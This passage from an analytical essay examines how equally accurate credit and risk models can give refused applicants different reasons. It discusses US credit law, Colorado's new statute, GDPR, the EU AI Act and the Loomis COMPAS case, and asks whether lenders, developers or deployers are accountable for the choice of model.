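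The two percentages also show that the disagreement is predictable, so "lottery" doesn't describe it well. Thackshanaramana says complementary views would produce structured differences, but elsewhere describes the disagreement between model types as "highly structured". The paper concedes that someone choosing between a tree and a linear model might find the disagreement informative.

The idea of complementary views is therefore still plausible, although it can't cover every case. It is hard to defend when an input counts against an applicant in one model and in their favour in another. Even where it is right, the applicant gets only one of the views and acts on it. Someone who reads "few accounts" might open another account, while someone who reads "short history" can only wait.

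### An effect that nobody noticed

A lender might say that it chose the trees for their accuracy and never thought about the letters. Whether it still chose the reasons in those letters depends on what the people selecting the model knew and wanted.

Sometimes they intend the effect. Hancox-Li warns of a moral hazard, in which an organisation picks the model whose explanations the public will find most acceptable, for example because race and gender appear unimportant in it. Such a choice may well exist. Hancox-Li cites work by Dong and Rudin on recidivism data, where good models that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, and vice versa. An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, also described by Hancox-Li, suggests that the tactic could work. Participants saw different explanations of the same black-box model for bail decisions, all about equally faithful to its predictions.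 They found the model much more acceptable when the explanation left out factors they considered inappropriate, such as race and gender. That experiment varied the explanation of a single model, but an organisation with a choice of models could get the same benefit without saying anything false about the one it uses.

In other cases the lender foresees the effect but doesn't intend it. It compares sample letters, sees that the main reason will often change from debts to short history, and picks the trees for their accuracy anyway.

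The lender is negligent about this effect if it had reason to compare the letters and could easily have done so, but never did. Freiesleben and colleagues also sort modelling choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, but these categories don't capture this negligence, because a lender can choose a type of model intentionally and still be negligent about how that choice affects its letters.

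The objection is correct about negligent cases. A farmer who carelessly leaves a gate open has not chosen to let the cattle out, but is still at fault when they escape. Selecting a model always helps to determine the reasons, but it is a choice of reasons only when the people selecting it intend or foresee the effect. If they could easily have found out and didn't, they should be criticized for carelessness. The conclusion that "model selection is an explanation choice" therefore overstates what lenders do now, though it becomes more accurate as more of them learn that the reasons can differ.

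### What is a reason about?

Whether any one set of reasons is right depends on what the reasons are meant to describe. For example, "Your debts are too high" could mean at least three things.

| What the reason is about | What it says about Ben | How someone could challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's calculation | His debts added the most to his estimated risk | Recalculate the risk |
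| A pattern in the world | Debts like his go with a higher chance of default | Collect better data or compare other good models |
| The justification | His debts are a good enough ground for refusing him | Argue that the ground is irrelevant, unfair or unlawful |

One set of reasons correctly describes the model's calculation once the lender has chosen the model, the output to explain, the explanation method and the reference point. For example, Ben's debts are the main reason under the scorecard, and anyone with the formula and the averages can check this.

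Patterns in the world are harder to establish. Hancox-Li argues that an explanation is better evidence of a real pattern if it is robust, meaning that several at least partly independent methods lead to it. If each of three independent methods has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If Ben's debts are among the reasons from every good model, that is some evidence that debts matter beyond any one model. If the reasons differ between good models, no single model's reasons can establish whether debts matter in this way. Wang and colleagues make the same point about post-hoc explanations, each of which describes only one of the many mappings from inputs to outcome that the data allow.

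However, models trained on the same loans are not fully independent, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far they count as separate methods. If the lender's records leave out certain debts, every model will lack that information. Agreement among ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent studies.

Even if only one accurate model existed, its accuracy would not prove that its reasons describe the person correctly. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show this with a short argument. Let o stand for everything the lender has recorded, including who repaid, and z for something hidden, such as a borrower's character. Any account of how the hidden fact relates to the records can be written as

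p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o),

where p(o) is the distribution of the records and q(z | o) is the probability of the hidden fact given the records. Adding up over all values of z gives p(o) again, whatever q is. Suppose a fifth of borrowers with late payments default. One account is that these borrowers are careless, and another is that their wages arrive irregularly. Both fit the records perfectly, and more records of the same kind could not decide between them.

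Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects them. The employer has applied a pattern found in other people to this applicant, attributed a personal quality to the applicant and decided how to treat them. The model's accuracy alone doesn't justify any of these steps.

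Using a readable model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each late payment really adds 2 points of risk and irregular income adds 3, but the lender has no record of whether income is irregular. If a linear model leaves out an input, the weight it gives to another input changes by

(effect of the missing input) × (covariance of the two inputs) / (variance of the included input).

If the covariance divided by the variance is 0.5, the scorecard will give each late payment 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 points. Anyone can see the 3.5-point weight, but 1.5 of those points reflect irregular income. A letter citing late payments would accurately describe the scorecard, and the scorecard might predict well, but the weight would overstate what late payments contribute on their own.

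Prediction can still be legitimate under this argument. Mukundan and colleagues accept that an association can support a sound forecast without explaining the outcome. A lender can more safely say "applicants with your record default more often" than "you are careless with money".

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a refused applicant needs a justification more than a technical explanation. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a result) and the context of justification (the grounds that support it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not to report which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than say that the expert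 decided, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score.

Górski thinks a lender explaining a loan decision should set out the facts of the application and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connect them in a logical argument. The lender should also explain which kinds of data it used in the decision, how it used them and why they are relevant. A list of weights would not be enough. Lawyers in studies that Górski cites, including Górski's own, struggled to understand the output of explanation methods, and applicants would probably find it at least as difficult.

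Górski is right that a true account of a calculation can fail to justify a decision. If a model counts an applicant's postcode against them, accurately reporting this doesn't make it an acceptable ground for refusal. But a justification can't replace the account of the calculation. If the lender used the trees, which refused Ben because of his short history, it could still write a persuasive case for refusing him because of his debts. But if he then paid off $5,000, the trees would refuse him again. Górski wants applicants to get knowledge they can act on, and for that the justification has to match what the model does.

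This is also a problem for Górski's suggestion that a language model could draft the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods. Górski acknowledges that language models can state falsehoods and proposes adding a layer of logical rules written by experts. Those rules would have to check that the grounds in the letter are the ones that affected the score, because a convincing letter can still cite grounds that played no part in the decision.

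Freiesleben and colleagues offer a way to test whether the refusal itself is unjustified when other good models would have given Ben different reasons. If 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, at least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct given the applicant's true risk. The applicant can use this to challenge a refusal. But if all 100 models refuse Ben, that minimum is zero, however much their reasons differ. To contest the refusal, he would have to show that the lender had wrong information about him, overlooked something important, or relied on an unacceptable reason.

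## What does the law require of the reasons, and does it reach the choice of model?

US credit law and EU law both give a refused applicant like Ben a right to some account of the model the lender used, but not a right to hear that an equally accurate model would have refused him for a different reason. The few rules that require a lender or developer to explain why it chose a particular model mostly produce documents for regulators, which applicants never see. Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

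### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an application, close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender therefore can't just tell Ben that he failed to reach the qualifying score.

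The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, publishes official comments on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must cite the real factor even if the applicant would find it puzzling, and the CFPB gives the age of a car as an example.

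Under these rules, a lender can't take its reasons from a logistic regression if a neural network made the decision. It would also risk breaking them by using the observational version of SHAP, because the letter could cite an input the system had not scored.

The CFPB gives lenders much more freedom in how they rank the factors. The comment reads: "The regulation does not require that any one method be used for selecting reasons". It then describes two acceptable methods, both of which select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

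The two methods can themselves disagree. Suppose a scorecard has two inputs and a pass mark of 60, and the lender refuses an applicant with 50 points. (The numbers are invented.)

| Input | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Below those who just passed | Below all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debts | 30 | 34 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Length of history | 20 | 26 | 27 | 6 | 7 |

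The length of the applicant's history is the main reason under the first method, and debts are the main reason under the second. The lender may use either method. The earlier scorecard example measured from the maximum, which is not one of the two methods the CFPB lists, so a lender that measures this way should check how often its results differ from theirs.

Regulation B thus allows different reasons even for a single model, and it doesn't mention other models. The lender would comply whether it used the scorecard and told Ben about his debts or used the boosted trees and told him about his short history.

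The order of the steps in a lender's process can also affect the reasons. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender automatically refuses an applicant because of a particular factor, such as a bankruptcy, it must cite that factor.

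Some applicants receive reasons from two models in one letter. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB's comment, these factors don't replace the reasons ECOA requires. If the score came from a credit bureau's model and the lender used its own model to make the decision, the two lists can differ and both be correct.

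### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed black-box models in two policy statements. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), considers lenders that can't accurately identify their reasons for a refusal because their algorithms are too complex. It concludes that the duty to give reasons applies to them in full, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

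This statement came closer than any other federal statement on these notices to restricting the choice of model, but it excluded only models that a lender can't explain accurately. If the lender can explain the boosted trees accurately, it could use either the trees or the scorecard.

In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". That description fits a simple model trained to imitate a black box. It fits SHAP less well when an algorithm computes the attributions exactly, as some do for tree-based models. A lender can then check the calculation, but it can't use an accuracy test to decide whether to compare Ben with the average applicant or with those who only just passed.

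The second statement, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample letters. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the list if it doesn't describe the real one. The CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough when a model refused someone because of their profession, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it affects income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or the goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

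The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, and records no reinstatement. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" because the agency is still reviewing its guidance.

The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, as the CFPB stated in the second one, and much of their content came from rules that remain in force.

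| Point | Where it comes from | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons must be specific and include the principal ones | Regulation B | in force |
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors scored | Official comment on Regulation B | in force |
| Ticking the nearest box is not enough if the box is wrong | Appendix C to Regulation B | in force |
| A lender may not use a model that it can't explain accurately | Circular 2022-03 | withdrawn |
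| A lender must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | Circular 2022-03, footnote | withdrawn |
| "Insufficient projected income" is probably too vague if the real reason is the applicant's profession | Circular 2023-03 | withdrawn |

A court could still reach the conclusions in the withdrawn documents by applying the rules in force. If the reasons must be accurate, a lender that can't produce accurate reasons breaks the rule, whatever kind of model it uses. Guidance from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But lenders no longer have a current statement from the regulator that it expects them to validate their explanation methods.

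### Must a US lender justify its choice of model?

Until July 2026, Regulation B provided an indirect way to challenge a lender's choice of model. Under its "effects test", a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. If many models were about equally accurate, a lender might have had to explain why it didn't use one with a smaller disparity between groups.

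The CFPB (2026) amended this part of Regulation B in April. Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), explains that the amendment will remove every reference to the effects test on July 21, and that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Even the old test would not have covered Ben's problem, because it concerned who gets credit, and two models that refuse the same people have the same disparities, however much their reasons differ.

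The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have also asked banks to consider alternatives. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, described comparing a model with alternative theories and approaches as "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process". Developers were also supposed to document the theory behind the model and explain its methods in detail, including their limitations.

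The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on April 17, replaced SR 11-7 and is less demanding. Testing now "may include" comparing alternative assumptions and methods. Validation still involves assessing and documenting "key modeling choices", and for some models the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models. However, they expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

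The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank could compare a scorecard with boosted trees, record that the trees predicted defaults better, and follow the guidance without anyone looking at a refusal letter. But examiners may start asking more detailed questions. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the OCC is giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

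### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers many more kinds of decision than ECOA but requires less explanation. It applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Bail and parole are not on the list. The governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect and would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

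The new law has no such requirement. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also explain how to request further details, such as the system's name, its version number, and the categories and sources of the personal data it used. People can have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The human reviewer must have access to the "principal factors used to generate the output", but the act does not give the affected person a right to see them.

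ECOA still entitles a refused borrower to the principal reasons, and a lender's federal notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets both sets of requirements. If someone like Ben paid off his debts and the lender refused him again, he could ask for the version number of the model used each time and find out whether the lender had changed its model, but not why.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The attorney general's department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.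 Crenshaw objected that the attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law. On November 20, however, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's new rules on automated decisions.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

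The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about how organisations use their personal data. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

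The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on February 27, 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer was not creditworthy, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at it. The Court had already held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

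The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

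The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. That explanation depends heavily on the model. Ben would hear about the effect of a smaller debt if the lender used the scorecard, and of a longer credit history if it used the boosted trees. Each explanation would meet the "actually applied" standard for its own model. Like the similar standard in US credit law, this one doesn't require any justification for using that model.

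The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a more specific right, which member states have had to apply since November 20, 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so borrowers keep the right even if a loan officer makes the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

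The directive also restricts what lenders may consider. They must base the assessment on relevant financial and economic information, such as income and expenses, and may not use sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks. These limits rule out some reasons whichever model the lender chooses. Lenders could normally still consider debts and length of credit history, so a lender could still choose between the two models that refuse Ben.

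### The AI Act and credit scoring

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. Annex III lists the uses the Act treats as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and some assessments of reoffending risk. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

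Lawyers disagree about whether Article 86 adds anything for credit applicants. It applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. On one reading, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already give refused borrowers an explanation, so Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring. On the other, it still applies where those laws don't. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, for example, and the GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer makes a real decision of their own. The second reading seems better, because the words "to the extent" suggest that other laws can displace the right in part.

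There is also a dispute about which scoring models count as AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some long-established methods fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, and they mention linear and logistic regression. The guidelines aren't binding, and it is unclear whether they exempt an ordinary credit scorecard. If they do, a lender could avoid Article 86 and the Act's documentation duties by choosing a scorecard over boosted trees. Ben would then have fewer rights under the Act with the more readable model, although he would keep his rights under the GDPR and the directive.

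Of the rules considered here, Annex IV comes closest to requiring a justification for the choice of model. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation that includes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The developer must also record what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. Choosing boosted trees over a linear model is surely a key design choice. But "the trees were slightly more accurate" would count as a rationale, and nothing in Annex IV requires the developer to find out how the choice affects the reasons people are given. The documentation is for regulators, so Ben would not see it.

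These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which were also postponed. Credit applicants therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2, 2027.

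### Accuracy for one person

The Act's accuracy requirements might also reach the choice of model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure how often equally accurate models disagree about a person and make the results available to deployers.

Frohnapfel and colleagues start their argument with Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't define accuracy. In its instructions to the bodies writing the technical standards, the Commission explained that the word means a system's ability to perform its task, and that statistical accuracy is only one way to measure this. They conclude that a high percentage of correct predictions across a whole data set may not be enough.

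Annex IV(3) requires developers to document a system's limits, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires them to give deployers similar information "when appropriate". According to Frohnapfel and colleagues, developers must therefore assess performance for individuals as well as for the whole data set.

Accuracy is hard to define for one person, because a prediction about Ben will turn out either right or wrong, and the lender doesn't know which when it decides. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using disagreement among equally accurate models as a substitute. If half the models would approve an applicant and half would refuse, they argue, the models can't make a reliable prediction about that applicant. The developer often doesn't know whom the deployer will assess, so it should supply a tool that measures disagreement for anyone.

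The measure is called the conflict ratio. Let R be a set of models with similar accuracy. For a person x, let n₁ be the number of models in R that approve and n₀ the number that refuse. The conflict ratio is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / |R|,

where |R| is the number of models in the set. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. It equals the minimum share of wrong models that Freiesleben and colleagues use to judge whether a refusal is unjustified.

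A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people in a data set whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. If δ is 0, a single conflicting prediction is enough for a person to count, as in Marx and colleagues' study of the COMPAS data. A higher δ picks out people for whom the models' predictions are more evenly split.

For most model types, nobody can list every good model. Frohnapfel and colleagues train a few hundred models with different settings on different random samples of the data, and keep those that are accurate enough. They tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so good models should split evenly on them. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same records, the trees mostly made the same predictions even on these cases, so much of the conflict went undetected. With only 200 trees trained on different random samples, the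 measured conflict was close to the true level. On the COMPAS data, 500 trees gave conflicting predictions for 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for a list of more than two million good trees.

A developer could therefore estimate conflict ratios with fairly little computation, at least for decision trees. But the results depend on which models count as equally accurate. In the tests on artificial data and on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. The best model of the employment data was right in about 78 percent of cases, so one that was right in about 68 percent would have counted as equally accurate. A lender would have good reason to reject such a model, so its disagreement with the best one would be little help in judging whether the lender's choice was arbitrary.

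The legal argument also has a weakness. Frohnapfel and colleagues end their quotations from Annex IV and Article 13 at "specific persons", but both provisions continue with "or groups of persons". A developer could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for groups such as applicants under 30 and applicants over 60. The words "specific persons" must still have some effect, but the Act doesn't clearly require an assessment of every individual, and it never mentions comparing models.

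Frohnapfel and colleagues are appropriately cautious in places. They describe conflict ratios as one possible way to comply, and accept that technical standards, unfinished when they wrote, will settle how developers must measure performance. They recommend that deployers involve a human when the conflict ratio is high, but acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires. Their proposal is best understood as a sensible way to carry out a vague duty.

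### Does the argument extend to reasons?

The conflict ratio measures disagreement about decisions. Suppose 100 good models all refuse Ben, but 60 do so mainly because of his debts and 40 mainly because of his short history. His conflict ratio is 0, so the tool would report no conflict.

A developer could easily adapt the measure by taking the models that reach the same decision about a person and calculating the share whose main reason differs from the most common one. For Ben, that share would be 0.4. The developer would have to use the same explanation method and reference point for every model, or the measure would mix different sources of disagreement. The measure would also have to include more than one model type. Frohnapfel and colleagues assume that the developer has already chosen the type, so their tool would compare trees with other trees but not with a scorecard.

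The legal argument is harder to adapt to explanations. When models disagree about whether Ben will repay, some of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is evidence of inaccuracy. But if one model relies on his debts and another on his short history, accurate explanations of the two will give different reasons. A duty to report accuracy therefore doesn't obviously cover disagreement between explanations.

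That duty might cover explanations if a developer sells its score together with a list of reasons. Under the Act, performance means achieving the system's intended purpose, which the developer defines and which could include giving reasons. Even then, the natural test would be whether the reasons correctly describe the developer's own model.

Disagreement between models matters more if the reasons are meant to describe a pattern in the world. Article 13 is a better basis than the accuracy requirements for making developers report that disagreement. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A loan officer who thinks a short history is the only sound ground for refusing Ben has misinterpreted the output, and could avoid that mistake by knowing that the reason would be his debts under many equally good models. Regulators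 could reasonably read Article 13 as requiring developers to disclose this. But the article doesn't mention other models, and a developer could just as reasonably answer that it has to explain only the system it sells.

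## Who is accountable for the choice, the developer or the deployer?

A refusal like Ben's often involves at least two organisations: the developer that built the model, and the lender that used it and signed the letter. Suppose Ben pays off $5,000, as the letter based on the scorecard suggested, and the lender refuses him again because it has switched to the boosted trees. He could ask who caused the second refusal, who has to answer for it, and who has to compensate him, and each question may have a different answer.

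A party causes an outcome if it makes a difference to it, so the developers of both models and the manager who switched between them all helped to cause Ben's second refusal. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an accountable actor must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. The forum could be Ben, a regulator, a court or a journalist. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. The lender is accountable to Ben because it owes him reasons, but perhaps nobody is liable, since both letters accurately described the model in use.

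The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes accountability from liability. Under liability, once a victim has found someone to pay, no one else may have to answer for the harm. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, so the lender's legal duty to give reasons doesn't settle whether the developer should also answer for the model.

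### Three tests

Most philosophers accept at least three conditions for holding someone morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person had some control over the outcome, could have considered the consequences, and was free to act differently. For the choice of a model, these conditions suggest three tests:

1. Control: could the party have selected a different model, or declined to use this one?
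2. Knowledge: could it have found out, at reasonable cost, that other good models would give different reasons?
3. Repair: can it now explain the choice, correct a mistake or change the model?

The control test combines two of the philosophers' conditions. The repair test is included because Ben needs someone who can do something about his refusal, although it isn't a condition for blame. A bank that inherits a model by taking over another bank did not choose it and may know little about the alternatives. It should still answer to the people it refuses, because nobody else can reconsider their applications.

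The knowledge test covers what a party could have known, because otherwise a lender could escape accountability by never comparing letters. What a party could have known changes over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a computer worm when worms were new and didn't expect it to spread so fast. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, Breiman described the Rashomon effect in 2001, but Brunet and colleagues did not publish their measurements of differing reasons in credit until 2022. A lender that never compared its models' reasons had a better excuse in 2010 than it would have now.

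Control over the choice of model is a matter of degree. Ganesh and colleagues don't count a choice as intentional if a developer picks a ready-made model because nothing else is available. A small lender with only one score it can afford is in a similar position, although it could still decide how much weight to give the score.

### When the lender builds the model

A lender that builds its own model passes all three tests. It chose the model, probably trained several others, and can change both the model and the decision. To Ben, the lender is a single organisation and should answer as one.

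It may be hard to find anyone inside the lender who made the choice. A data scientist picks the boosted trees for their accuracy, a credit manager sets the threshold, and a compliance officer approves the wording of the letters. Each does a reasonable job, but none compares the letters that different models would produce. The lender is still accountable for the choice, because it decided how to divide the work.

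### When the lender buys a score

If the lender buys a score, the developer chooses the model that produces it. The lender decides whether to buy it, where to set the threshold and often how to rank the reasons. The lender can ask the developer how the reasons from the models it rejected compare with those from the model it chose. The lender can also score its past applicants with a rival's model.

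The developer and the lender can also fix different things. The lender can reconsider Ben's application and correct its own records, but only the developer can change the model, and it may have no contact with Ben. So it would be reasonable to expect the developer to explain why it chose this model, and the lender to explain why it bought the score and what it asked before buying it.

A developer's choice can also affect many lenders. Ganesh and colleagues warn that shared components can lead to similar outcomes across different organisations. If five lenders use the same score, Ben may get the same main reason from all five and take this as strong evidence that the reason is right, even though all five reasons come from one model.

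### When a court uses a secret tool

Control and knowledge were much more separate in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high-risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

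Several parties contributed to this use of COMPAS. Northpointe built it and treated its method as a trade secret. In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Corrections selected it for use by correctional officers statewide. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution urged the judge to consider the scores, although the COMPAS report carried a warning that they were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) adds that the tool's developer has said he didn't design it for sentencing.

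Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the one recording 12 earlier arrests. Checking them would let him correct a wrong entry, but it wouldn't tell him how much the arrests had counted toward the score or whether they had counted more than his age.

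The lawyers couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis's side believed the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state's side believed it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of their own sex. The court couldn't settle the question because the method was secret, but it approved the use of sex on the ground that this made the scores more accurate.

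The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

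These rules sensibly make the judge answer for the sentence, but they deal poorly with the score. The trial judge said that Loomis's sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. If so, the score didn't harm Loomis, but it also served little purpose. If a score does change the sentence in another case, the judge can't explain that part of the decision, however good the independent reasons are.

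Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused without explanation, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake. The company had an obvious financial interest, but the court could have allowed for that when it read the brief.

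Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. The study appeared in a journal in 2014, two years after the Department of Corrections selected COMPAS, so it is more relevant to the department's decision to keep the tool than to its original choice. By 2016 the department could have known that a model simple enough to print in a sentencing report might perform as well.

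The department therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. Neither the judge nor Loomis could choose a different model. Northpointe knew most about the model and the department decided that Wisconsin would use it, but neither was a party to the case in its own right. Critics have concentrated on the court. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that it had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. By contrast, the vendor, equivant, published a notice, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, reporting that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

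A hospital that uses a vendor's secret risk score divides the roles in much the same way. A purchasing committee chooses the tool, and a doctor who had no say in the choice reads the score. The doctor can often check the score by examining the patient or ordering a test before acting, whereas a judge can't test a prediction of reoffending before passing sentence.

### When software picks the model

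Suppose a team at a lender uses a program that trains several hundred models and keeps the most accurate one, which turns out to be a set of boosted trees. No one on the team decided to use trees, so they may feel that the software made the choice.

If the team blames the program for the choice of model, it is using the computer as what Nissenbaum calls a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues repeat the comparison with a bullet, which helps to cause a death but which nobody blames. The team decided to use the program, told it which types of model to try and made accuracy the only criterion. The team could have added another criterion or looked at the next most accurate models.

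Accuracy may not even have separated the candidates. Suppose the trees are right about 80.3 percent of 10,000 held-out loans and the best scorecard about 80.1 percent, a difference of 20 loans. (The numbers are invented.) If exactly one of the two models is right on a tenth of the loans, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.10 / 10,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

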